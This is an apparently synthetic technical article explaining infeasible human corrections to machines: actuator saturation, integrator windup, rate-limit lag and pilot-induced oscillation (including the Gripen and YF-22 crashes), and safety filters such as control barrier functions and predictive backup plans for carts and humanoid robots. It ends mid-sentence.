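# Human corrections that an AI system cannot feasibly carry out

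## What makes a correction infeasible

A correction is an action or instruction by which a person tries to change what a machine is doing, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car or a user types a new order to a software agent. Some corrections are infeasible because the machine cannot carry them out from its current state. For example, suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s² when its supervisor orders it to stop at a line 1 m ahead. Stopping from speed v with a braking limit b takes a distance of at least v²/(2b), which here is 2 m. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart crosses the line at √(2² − 2·1·1), or about 1.4 m/s, and stops 1 m beyond it.

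The order was sensible enough. The cart could have carried it out half a second earlier, when the line was 2 m away, and a cart with brakes twice as strong could carry it out now.

In control engineering, the cart's state is its position and speed. An action is what the controller sends at a given moment, here an acceleration, and the dynamics are how the state changes in response to each action. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps the machine's observations to its actions. The feasible set contains the actions or motions that the machine can execute from its present state within its physical and safety limits. For the cart's brake, the set runs from 0 to 1 m/s². Stopping within 1 m takes 2 m/s², which is outside the feasible set, so the order is an infeasible correction. The commanded action is 2 m/s² of braking, the executed action (what reaches the brakes) is 1 m/s²,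 and the measured motion is how the cart then moves, which on a wet floor may mean slowing by less than 1 m/s².

### How machines learn from corrections

A correction may affect a system's later behaviour, because many systems store corrections and train on them. Interactive imitation learning means training a policy on corrections that a person gives while the policy is running. The older approach, behavioural cloning, records an expert at work and trains a policy to copy the recording. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why behavioural cloning goes wrong in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the copy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because the first mistake leads to situations that the recording never covered, where the copy makes more mistakes.

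Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy runs, and an expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. A new policy is trained on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. They tested this on a racing game, with a human supplying the correct steering for each game image. After 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track, while plain copying of the expert's laps did not improve with more data. The formal guarantee is relative to the best policy the learner could represent, so the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists achievable loss at the visited states among the guarantee's assumptions.

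In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's labels are never executed. The original algorithm also allows a mixture, in which a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether to execute the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected to both because people steer by feedback, and they give worse labels when they get none or when control switches back and forth, which feels like a lagging actuator. Also, if a label is never executed, the vehicle's motion can't show that it was infeasible. Someone could label a thousand frames "brake at 2 m/s²" without ever finding out that the vehicle couldn't do it.

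HG-DAgger ("human-gated") lets the person decide when to take control. The policy drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes sole control until the situation is safe again, and hands it back. Only the expert's actions during these interventions enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the result on a real car weaving between simulated stationary vehicles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, DAgger's policy had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. They warn that the test involved too little driving for these results to carry statistical weight. The basic scheme remains in use in *I3L* (2026), which applies interactive imitation learning to mobile robots that have to coordinate their whole bodies.

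Human supervisors can misjudge when a machine needs correction. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm sorting coloured shapes. They tended to withhold necessary corrections from a robot that usually failed and were more prone to give unnecessary ones to a robot that usually succeeded, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. A log of takeovers is therefore a poor record of when the machine needed help, which is a separate issue from whether it could use the help it got.

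### Four kinds of infeasibility

The cart illustrates the plainest kind: the actuator cannot produce the action. A motor has a maximum torque and a brake a maximum grip.

A correction can also be infeasible because the robot's body cannot reach the required pose. This is easy to underestimate, because a hand that can get to a spot may be unable to get there at the right angle. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) modelled 25 two-armed robots and tested 64 tool directions at each of 10,075 positions. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, a humanoid's arm could reach 55% of positions in at least one direction, but on average covered only 41% of the directions. The figures were 53% and 33% for wheeled robots with a lift, and 91% and 75% for table-mounted arms. An operator who judges by reach alone will therefore sometimes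 order a grasp that no set of joint angles can achieve. Letting the shoulder shift by up to 15 cm increased the reachable area to between 3.4 and 5.5 times its original size. A tool 10 cm longer added 39% more reachable positions but brought the joints closer to their limits. These results cover only geometry, so a pose the arm can reach may still fail under a heavy load.

A correction can also be possible to carry out now but make failure unavoidable later. Suppose there is a wall at the line and the cart is 3 m from it, still moving at 2 m/s. The cart can follow an order to hold that speed for one more second. It will then be 1 m from the wall and will hit it at 1.4 m/s even under full braking. The cart can avoid the wall only while v² ≤ 2bd, where d is the distance left.

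A system's viability kernel is the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) extends the idea to pairs of a state and an action. A pair is viable if the state is in the kernel and the action leads to another state in the kernel. The order to hold speed is given in a state inside the kernel but leads to one outside it, so it belongs to what the paper calls the critical set. For noisy machines, where certainty about all future time is unrealistic, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite horizon and counts a state as lost when failure within that horizon is highly probable under any control.

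How much this kind matters in practice depends on the machine. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied simple models of a running leg, in which the action is the angle of the leg at landing. They first excluded pairs of state and action that are impossible because the foot would start underground, then pairs that lead to a fall on that same step. Next, they repeatedly removed any pair that led to a state with no remaining options, but found almost none to remove. In their models, an action that avoided an immediate fall nearly always left a way to avoid falling indefinitely. One likely reason is that each action determines a whole stride. A cart that receives a new command many times a second has far more opportunity to reach a state it can't recover from through commands that each seem harmless.

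Supervisors also cannot judge viability by looking at the scene. Kelly and colleagues note that a point on open road may already lie in a region of inevitable collision. Automatic checks can be wrong too. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods on a simulated vehicle with limited acceleration near an obstacle. Two of them, which commit to an escape manoeuvre immediately or almost immediately, rejected many states in which the vehicle could safely have continued for a while and escaped later. A machine that relies on such a check can therefore treat some feasible corrections as infeasible.

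The remaining kind of infeasible correction depends on information the robot lacks. For example, an operator standing in the room can see a block outside the robot's camera view and steer the nearer hand to it. The arm can make that movement, but a policy acting alone cannot tell from the camera image which hand is nearer. Policies that the Maniformer team trained on such demonstrations picked the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. Giving operators the robot's own view barely helped (53%) if they already knew where the block was. When operators first leaned the robot over to look and then chose a hand, the trained policy chose correctly every time.

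*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes the general condition, in which two states produce identical readings on the learner's sensors, but the teacher can tell them apart and acts differently in each. Any policy that runs on those readings must respond to both states in the same way, so it cannot match the teacher in both, however much data it gets. Copying the teacher can then do more harm than good. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. One door needs a code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, and the good door changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. A learner that copies the teacher without that knowledge opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average,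 when learning the code would have earned it 1 point.

The word "infeasible" fits this kind of correction a little awkwardly, because the machine can execute each correction while the person is giving it but cannot learn a policy that would reproduce them. This kind belongs with the others because it also puts actions in the training data that the learner cannot produce on its own.

### Where infeasible corrections come from

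One source of infeasible corrections is embodiment mismatch, a difference in body, strength, speed or senses between teacher and machine. A person may demonstrate a motion that suits human hips and wrists but that the machine may be unable to copy. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), one cannot assume that a learner can follow the same sequence of states as a demonstrator with different dynamics. A person may also be mistaken about the machine. A supervisor who believes that the cart brakes at 2 m/s² will give exactly the order in the example, which would be right if the cart did brake at that rate.

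A correction that would have worked can fail if it comes too late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated driving and found that they sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash, either because they reacted too slowly or because they saw the mistake developing and waited to see whether the policy would recover. In a separate test on a simulated humanoid, HG-DAgger trained on equal amounts of intervention data earned an average reward of 4,165 when the delays were short and 3,343 when they were long. The expert in that test was itself a trained policy, so human clumsiness cannot explain the gap.

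Equipment also adds delay, in the network, the filters, the motors and the returning video. In the Maniformer team's simulated teleoperation (control from a distance), 200 ms of extra delay doubled the time operators needed to reach a 2 cm target, from about 13 to 26 seconds. For a mobile robot, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports the first significant loss of speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 ms. In 200 ms the cart covers 0.4 m. If the operator orders the stop when the screen shows the line 2 m away, the cart is actually 1.6 m away and crosses the line at about 0.9 m/s.

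Remote operators usually cannot feel what the machine touches, so they command forces that they would not apply with their own hands. Operators in *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026) deformed the cup they were handling in 44.4% of trials when they had no display of force, and in 13.3% when arrows showed the force. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) also reports overly strong grips and excessive insertion forces, though force feedback raised successful gear assemblies only from 85 to 93 in 100. A small pilot study in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) suggests that watching is a weak substitute for touch because the hand and the object hide the contact points from the camera.

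The control method can reduce or worsen this problem, as tests with doors show. A hinge permits only one path, and an operator's commands never follow it exactly. In the Maniformer team's tests, a stiff controller, which held closely to the commanded position, pushed against the hinge with up to 120.5 N and opened the door in 83.3% of trials. A compliant controller, which yields to contact, peaked at 34.6 N and succeeded every time. The robot's own sensors can also help. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) pause a robot and call for a human demonstration when the measured force differs too much from the force its policy predicted.

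### What a system can do with an infeasible correction

The simplest response is to execute the correction as far as possible, so the cart brakes at 1 m/s² and overshoots. Another response, projection, replaces the command with the closest feasible one under a stated measure of distance. For a single brake, this also gives 1 m/s², but the two responses differ when one limit ties several commands together, as tyre grip ties braking to steering. With the wall in place, a designer might add a safety filter, which checks each command and, as *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it, steps in only when the command would compromise future safety. The filter would let the supervisor hold 2 m/s until the wall was 2 m away, then brake the cart.

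In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both influence the machine. For example, the supervisor might keep the steering while the controller handles the brake. A system can also treat the correction as evidence of what the person wanted. If the supervisor was concerned about a box just past the line, swerving would be better than braking. A learner can also give the correction less weight in training. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) does this with human demonstrations, using the robot's accumulating experience to estimate which motions its body can reproduce.

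The machine can instead report the problem, for instance by displaying the earliest point at which it can stop. Reporting matters most when no small adjustment will rescue the task. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that interactive corrections assume the overall plan is still viable, and when it is not, the system needs a new plan.

Which of these responses is useful depends on why the correction is infeasible. Projection can help when an order calls for more braking than the brakes can deliver, but it does not help with the hidden block, because the command to use the nearer hand was already feasible. In that case, the useful responses are to discount the demonstration, report that the cameras do not cover the block, or have the robot look first.

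## How actuator limits change a command

A brake that delivers its maximum when the command asks for more, as the cart's does, is an example of magnitude saturation. Zhuang, van Meer and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Learning Control for Closed-Loop Systems with Actuator Saturation using Alternating Projection*, write it as

sat(U, ū) = sgn(U) · min(|U|, ū),

where U is the command, ū is the actuator's limit and sgn(U) is +1 or −1 depending on the command's sign.

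Saturation weakens a single actuator's action without changing its direction, but with several actuators the direction can change too. Suppose a correction calls for joint speeds of (2, 1) in a two-jointed arm, and neither joint can turn faster than 1. Clipping each speed separately gives (1, 1). The joints now turn equally fast, instead of the first turning twice as fast as the second, so the hand generally starts moving in a different direction from the one the operator wanted. Halving both speeds gives (1, 0.5), which keeps the ratio, so the hand starts moving in the right direction at half the speed. In general, scaling means finding the joint that exceeds its limit by the largest factor and dividing every speed by that factor.

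Scaling slows the second joint even though it could have turned at the commanded speed. The clipped command is also closer to the original in straight-line distance (1, against 1.12 for the scaled command), so a projection that minimises that distance would produce the clipped command, which bends the path.

### Integrator windup

Many controllers have an integral term, which adds up the error over time so that even a small persistent error eventually produces a command large enough to remove it. If the actuator saturates, the error persists and the sum keeps growing without affecting the motion. This is called integrator windup, and it causes problems afterwards, when the controller has to reduce the accumulated sum.

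For example, suppose a cart is rolling downhill at 6 m/s and its supervisor orders it to slow to 5 m/s. The slope is so steep that full braking, 1 m/s², only keeps the cart from speeding up. The braking command comes entirely from an integral term, which adds 0.5 m/s² for every second that the cart is 1 m/s too fast. After 4 seconds of full braking, the command has risen from 1 to 3 m/s². Then the ground levels out. The cart reaches 5 m/s one second later, but the command is now 3.25 m/s², so the brake stays fully on. The command takes another 3 seconds to fall back to 1 m/s², where the brake begins to ease, and by then the cart has slowed to 2 m/s.

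A standard remedy is back-calculation, which feeds the gap between the commanded and the executed action back into the integral. If I is the integral term, e the error, and k and b are constants, then

dI/dt = k·e + b·(sat(u) − u),

where u is the total command. While the actuator can do what the controller commands, the second term is zero. Once the actuator saturates, the second term pulls the integral back towards the limit. With k = 0.5 and b = 5, the command on the slope settles at 1.1 m/s² instead of climbing to 3, and the brake starts to ease almost as soon as the cart reaches 5 m/s. A simpler alternative is to stop integrating during saturation.

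Windup can also build up over repeated attempts at a task. In iterative learning control, a machine repeats the same motion and adjusts a stored command after each trial to reduce the remaining error. Zhuang and colleagues point out that when the desired input is unattainable, the learner keeps raising the stored command even though the actuator is saturated. In their simulation of 30 trials, the conventional method became unstable under the tighter of two actuator limits. Their version also limits the stored command, and its error still converged. This limit can't simply be set to the actuator's limit, which applies to the sum of the stored command and a feedback controller's command. An infeasible correction that a person repeats in every trial could cause the same problem if the learner raises the stored command after each shortfall.

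### How a speed limit becomes a delay

Actuators also have a maximum speed, or rate limit. *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* (Marino and Sodja, 2026) attributes this limit to the valve's maximum flow in hydraulic actuators, and mostly to the bearings and power supply in electric ones. A rate limit only delays a single movement, but if the command swings back and forth, the actuator may never catch up.

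A command A sin(ωt) has amplitude A, frequency ω in radians per second, and a maximum speed of Aω. An actuator with maximum rate R follows it exactly as long as R is at least Aω. When the ratio R/(Aω) drops slightly below 1, the actuator falls behind only around the fastest part of each swing. Marino and Sodja show that below about 0.537, the actuator always moves at full speed, up or down, so its position traces a triangle wave. In this state, called full saturation, the delay can be calculated from geometry.

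The actuator rises at rate R for half a cycle, which lasts π/ω, and then falls for the same time. From trough to peak it travels πR/ω, so its peak is πR/(2ω). It keeps rising while the command is above it and turns round when the command comes down to meet it. At the actuator's peak, therefore, the two are equal. But the command has already passed its own peak, by an angle φ, and a sine wave that is φ past its peak has the value A cos φ. Setting the two equal gives

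A cos φ = πR/(2ω), and so φ = arccos(πR/(2Aω)).

Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995), in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory*, give the same lag by the formula arccos(K), where K is the ratio of the output's peak to the command's peak. They note that the triangle model is exact for a limiter in software and approximate for a physical actuator that responds very quickly.

With A = 20°, ω = 6 rad/s and R = 40°/s, the ratio R/(Aω) is 0.333, well within the range for full saturation. The actuator swings only 10.5° to each side instead of 20°. It lags the command by arccos(0.524), or about 58°, which is 170 ms at this frequency.

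The actuator's peak, πR/(2ω), does not depend on A, so a larger command only increases the lag. If the person doubles the command to 40°, the actuator still swings 10.5° to each side, but the lag grows to 75°, or about 220 ms.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

People tend to push harder when a machine responds weakly or late. In an aircraft this can lead to pilot-induced oscillation, where the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. A correction is meant to oppose the swing, but if the lags of pilot and aircraft add up to half a cycle, it takes effect when the aircraft is already swinging back and adds to the motion. The pilot sees a bigger swing and makes a bigger correction, which saturates the actuators further and lengthens the delay. In the NASA study *Analysis of Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Tendencies of YF-12 Aircraft*, Smith and Berry found that abrupt corrections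 saturated a servo in the stabilising system, and that the extra lag made the oscillation more likely to continue.

A pilot's skill does not necessarily stop the oscillation. Klyde and colleagues explain that pilots come to recognise the rhythm of a sustained oscillation and can match it, up to about 3 Hz, with almost no delay of their own. The aircraft's lag alone then sets the frequency of the oscillation.

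Lag can set in very suddenly. If an actuator can just keep up with a command, making that command 1.9 times as large raises the lag from zero to 32°. National Academies Press' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes a test of an F-14 fighter with a backup control module that cut the maximum rate of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team approached a tanker in cautious steps, and the aircraft handled very well until it was about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°, before the probe came free. Recordings from a later flight with a similar event showed that the pilot's inputs tripled in the last seconds, when the pilot stopped following the tanker and began aiming at the basket.

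Pilots may also be unable to feel the limit. In some older aircraft, the stick became heavier when the hydraulic valve reached its stop. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer carries the pilot's commands to the actuators, so the stick does not become heavier at the limit unless the designers build in artificial resistance.

### The Gripen and YF-22 accidents

On 8 August 1993, a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed on the island of Långholmen during a flying display over Stockholm. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it steady, and the pilot's commands must act through the same surfaces. According to the official accident report, Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the stick briefly reached its right limit as the pilot rolled out of a slow turn, and the aircraft rolled about 20° past level. The pilot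 corrected left and forward, which drove the surfaces to their maximum rate. Each response then came later than the pilot expected, and swings built up in roll and pitch. When the pilot pulled back hard, the stabilising system was pushing the same way because of the delays, and the nose shot up. Full forward stick could not stop it. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, and the pilot ejected 6.2 seconds after starting to roll out.

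According to an analysis quoted in the National Academies Press chapter, the effective delay between the stick and the pitch response was under 100 ms before the surfaces saturated and around 800 ms afterwards. The aircraft had a warning for surfaces moving at their maximum rate, but it appeared one second after the hard pull, when the pilot could no longer do anything about it. The developers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each warning.

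Statens haverikommission blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot give commands faster than the surfaces could carry them out. The pilot had also exceeded the display's limit on angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), but later simulations showed that the aircraft could stall in this way at much lower angles. Its developers already knew that it could stall, but they considered the margin sufficient because they did not expect a pilot to steer so violently. Saab, the manufacturer, had found in simulated landings that pilots needed very extensive compensation to keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at their maximum rate. Its test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in real landings, so the surfaces probably reached that rate more often in real landings.

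Faults in the control system had also caused the loss of the first prototype in February 1989, with the same pilot flying. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, that aircraft began to swing violently from side to side as it came in to land.

The YF-22, the American prototype of the F-22 fighter, began to oscillate and crashed at Edwards Air Force Base on 25 April 1992. The National Academies Press chapter attributes the start of the oscillation to a change in how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The pilot raised the landing gear at low altitude with thrust vectoring (steering by swivelling the engine nozzles) switched on, against the test procedures, which made the response much stronger than the designers intended for low, slow flight. Small stick movements then made the tail surfaces move at close to their maximum rate, and the aircraft hit the runway after four or five oscillations.

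The flight data fit the triangle formula well. The oscillation had a frequency of 4.2 rad/s, and the maximum rates were 60°/s for the tail and 40°/s for the nozzles. Under full saturation, πR/(2ω) gives swings of 22° and 15°, and the recorded maxima were about 20° and 14°. Rate limiting did not start the oscillation, but it clearly dominated the motion once the oscillation had developed. Piloted simulators failed to reproduce the event.

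The pilots in the Gripen and YF-22 accidents both survived, although Marino and Sodja call the accidents fatal. About 15 people reported injuries after the Gripen crash in Stockholm, including a woman who spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

### Rate limiters that reverse with the stick

A feedback loop's phase margin is how much extra lag it can have before it becomes unstable. For an unstable fighter like the Gripen, the margin is typically 45°, according to *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997). The 58° lag in the worked example would exceed that margin, although the comparison is rough because a saturated actuator also moves less. The Gripen has software limiters ahead of its hydraulic servos to keep the servos from saturating. An ordinary software limiter adds the same lag, so Saab's engineers developed one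 that compensates for it.

Suppose a pilot suddenly commands 20°, then eases back to 15° when the surface, moving at 40°/s, has reached 10°. An ordinary limiter keeps moving the surface up because 15° is still above 10°, even though the pilot is now moving the stick the other way. A compensated limiter reverses the surface when the pilot reverses the stick. Like back-calculation, this method feeds the difference between the limiter's input and output back into the command.

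Moving the surface with the stick leaves a temporary offset between the surface and the command. If the surface goes down by 5° with the stick, the surface is at 5° while the command is 15°, and the limiter has to remove the 10° difference gradually. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters can recover much of the lost phase while keeping the offset small. Flight International reported that Saab had completed 30 test flights with new Gripen software containing 11 such filters, which eliminated the delay when the pilot quickly reversed the stick.

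### Why teleoperated robots face the same danger

An operator who steers a robot by watching it is part of the same kind of loop. Suppose the operator's hand swings 20 cm to each side once a second, and the robot's hand has to copy it but can move no faster than 0.5 m/s. By the triangle formula, the robot's hand swings 12.5 cm to each side and lags by 51°, or about 140 ms. An extra delay of 200 ms doubled reaching times in the Maniformer team's tests. If the network and video add that much here, the operator sees each movement about 340 ms late.

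Delay from saturation is also harder to get used to than a constant network delay, because it vanishes when the operator moves gently and grows during urgent corrections. This is an inference from the aircraft evidence, and how dangerous the delay is will depend on the robot. Statens haverikommission notes that a pilot in such an oscillation can only let go of the stick. Letting go should usually be enough for a robot arm that then holds its position. A walking robot is closer to the Gripen, because the joints that carry out the operator's command also keep it upright.

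## Replacing a command with the nearest allowed one

Clipping keeps a command within the actuator's limit at that moment without checking what happens next. Suppose the cart also has a motor that can accelerate it at up to 1 m/s². The cart is 3 m from a wall and moving at 2 m/s when its supervisor orders it to speed up at 1 m/s². The motor can do this, so clipping leaves the command unchanged, and within half a second the cart is going too fast to stop before it hits the wall.

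Projection can prevent this if the feasible set leaves out commands that would make failure unavoidable. At each step, the controller finds the command u that minimises

(u − u_p)ᵀ W (u − u_p),

where u_p is the person's command and W is a matrix of weights. The search has to respect the dynamics, the actuator limits and a safety constraint, for instance that the next state must be one from which the machine can still avoid failure. If the person's command already meets these conditions, the minimum is zero and the machine executes the command unchanged.

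The weights determine how much of each part of the request is kept. Suppose the supervisor orders 1 m/s² of braking and 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to avoid a box, but the tyres have only enough grip for 1 m/s² in total (the squares of the two can't add up to more than 1). With equal weights, the nearest allowed command is 0.71 m/s² of each. If steering errors count nine times as much as braking errors, it is 0.89 m/s² of steering and 0.46 m/s² of braking. Which is better depends on whether the supervisor cared more about avoiding the box or slowing down, which can't be determined from the formula.

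With a robot arm, the designer also has to choose how to measure which command is nearest. The joint speeds nearest to the requested ones don't necessarily give the nearest hand movement, because an error at the shoulder usually moves the hand further than the same error at the wrist. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) therefore measures changes mainly by how they affect the hands, any foot off the ground and the centre of mass, with posture second. Without this ordering, the filter could add unwanted motion when the robot reached a safety limit.

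### A control barrier function for the cart

A common way to write the safety constraint is with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The controller has to maintain

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine never leaves the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to cruise control with a limited force, where the car ahead takes the place of the wall.

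For the cart, a suitable h is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b).

The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate u (positive when the cart speeds up), so

ḣ = −v − vu/b.

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives, for a cart moving towards the wall,

u ≤ −b + αbh/v.

At d = 3 m and v = 2 m/s, with b = 1 m/s² and α = 1 per second, h is 1 m and the limit is −1 + 1/2 = −0.5 m/s². The allowed commands run from −1 to −0.5, and the nearest to the supervisor's +1 is −0.5. The supervisor orders the cart to speed up, but it brakes at half its maximum strength. Whether a learner records the order or the braking therefore determines whether it learns to speed up or brake in this situation. If the supervisor keeps ordering +1, the cart creeps up to the wall without touching it.

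The constant α sets how early the filter starts changing orders. With α = 4, the limit at the same point would be +1, so the filter would leave the order unchanged for the moment and the cart would have to brake harder later.

Because h is never negative in the safe set, the limit never drops below −b, so full braking is always allowed. A barrier based only on the distance d to the wall does not guarantee this. With α = 2, applying the condition to d requires v ≤ 2d, and applying it again to 2d − v gives u ≤ 4(d − v). At 2 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the cart must brake fully at once, but this rule allows it to hold its speed. Moments later the rule requires more braking than the brake can deliver, and the cart hits the wall at just over 0.5 m/s.

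Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, simulated essentially this cart with a wall on each side. One of their filters treated the cart as if it could change speed instantly. With a cautious setting, it kept the cart safe in 99.95% of episodes, but with a bolder one it failed in all of them. A barrier that accounted for the acceleration limit kept the cart safe in every episode and scored higher on the task than the cautious version. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports that in simulated cruise control, whether the optimisation has a solution also depends heavily on its parameters, though adjusting them during the drive kept it solvable.

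### Backup plans

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set, because at every step it searches for a plan that ends in safety. The filter proposed in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the requested action. All the actions and predicted states must stay within their limits, and the last state must be in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on. For the cart, a state in this set could be standing still in front of the wall. The machine executes only the first action, and then the filter plans again.

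Suppose the cart's filter works in steps of half a second. If the cart accelerated at +1 for one step, it would be 1.9 m from the wall, moving at 2.5 m/s, and would need 3.1 m to stop, so no backup plan exists. If it held its speed, it would be 2 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and would need exactly 2 m to stop. The filter therefore replaces +1 with 0, whereas the barrier with α = 1 gave −0.5. The backup plan is one step at constant speed followed by four of full braking.

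But the plan has to be long enough. If it covered only four steps, the cart could come to rest within it only by braking fully from the start, so the filter would order full braking 3 m from the wall. With three steps, the filter would find no plan that brings the cart to rest.

Half a second later, the filter already has a valid plan, which is to complete the four remaining steps of braking and then stand still. This is an example of recursive feasibility, which means that if an allowed action exists now and the machine takes it, an allowed action will exist at the next step too. This requires a terminal set in which the machine can remain and a model that predicts the motion correctly. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) notes that recursive feasibility does not depend on the requested input, so the filter will still have an allowed action whatever the supervisor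 orders at the next step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for terminal sets where a new plan of full length may not exist. When none exists, their filter plans one step less far ahead, which is always possible because the rest of the old plan still works. It keeps shortening the horizon until the machine reaches the terminal set. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing upright with a weak motor, without going more than 5° past the top. The algorithm broke this limit without the filter, but with it the algorithm stayed within the limit and succeeded after eight attempts (30 seconds of motion). They suggest that the same filter could override a student driver.

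Barrier functions and backup plans differ mainly in when the computation happens. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares them with reachability analysis, which calculates the largest possible safe set in advance. That calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it impractical for a robot with dozens of joints. A barrier function takes less computation but usually covers only part of the safe set, and finding one can be difficult. A predictive filter, which computes a backup plan, needs only a small terminal set but has to solve a larger problem while the machine is running.

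Some failures are hard to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. They trained a network to predict what the camera would see after each action, and a classifier to recognise spills. From these they learned which states lead to a spill whatever the robot does. Near such a state, their filter switches to a separate safety policy instead of projecting the command. The filter corrected a human operator's spill-prone movements on the real arm, and adding it to an imitation-trained policy cut its failures by 63.6%. The safety assurance covers only what the network has learned about the world.

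Abrupt switching can make the robot jitter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead samples up to 200 actions and takes the acceptable one closest to the request.

### Filters on humanoid robots

A filter can itself produce a command that a humanoid robot cannot carry out. Morton and colleagues tried a dance move in which the body leans so far over that nobody can do it without special shoes. They first used a standard minimum-change filter that kept the centre of mass above the original footprint and the joints within their limits. Its model let the whole body move freely in space, so the nearest "safe" motion lifted the feet off the ground, which the robot could not do. When they held the feet down without changing the model, the motion broke the safety limits. The filter worked once its model included the contact between the feet and the floor.

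Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, used separate controllers for reach and balance. Their robot, TOCABI, which is 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg, had to stand on one leg while its left hand followed a command that led out of reach. The first controller filtered the joint speeds to keep each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder. The second calculated joint torques that kept the forces under the foot within the limits for balance. TOCABI stayed upright, but it fell when the team left out these torques and used only position feedback at the joints. A hand command well within the arm's reach can therefore still need a separate check for balance.

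Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on an operator's live commands. The operator used a virtual-reality headset to make a Unitree G1 humanoid work one of two switches side by side on a wall. Before each session, the team built a model of the scene from the robot's head camera. The filter kept the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls, but left the chosen switch unprotected so that the tool could touch it. About 50 times a second, the filter searched for the joint speeds nearest to the commanded ones that would cover no more than 35% of the remaining distance to the 5 cm boundary in one step.

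The operator worked the chosen switch in 10 of 12 rounds. Both failures came after a change of target, and the operator blamed the tool's limited reach from where the robot stood. After each attempt, the operator deliberately steered towards the wrong switch, and the tool never touched it. The switches were not live. The team did not repeat these rounds without the filter, but they did compare filtered and unfiltered runs in simulation, where the robot pressed a button with its finger. All nine filtered runs ended safely, compared with five of nine unfiltered ones, though the filter used in simulation was more elaborate and had perfect knowledge of the scene.

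### Model error and conservatism

A filter's performance is limited by the accuracy of its model of the machine. Suppose the cart's filter assumes 1 m/s² of braking and acts as late as possible, but a wet floor reduces the actual braking to 0.8 m/s². The filter lets the cart hold 2 m/s until it is 2 m from the wall, and the cart hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. If the designer sets the filter for the wet floor, it will start braking 2.5 m from the wall even when the floor is dry, and will overrule some commands that the cart could have carried out safely. This loss of feasible commands is called conservatism.

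Designers usually accept some of it in exchange for a margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively along the backup plan, because prediction errors build up. Lee and colleagues add a term to the barrier condition:

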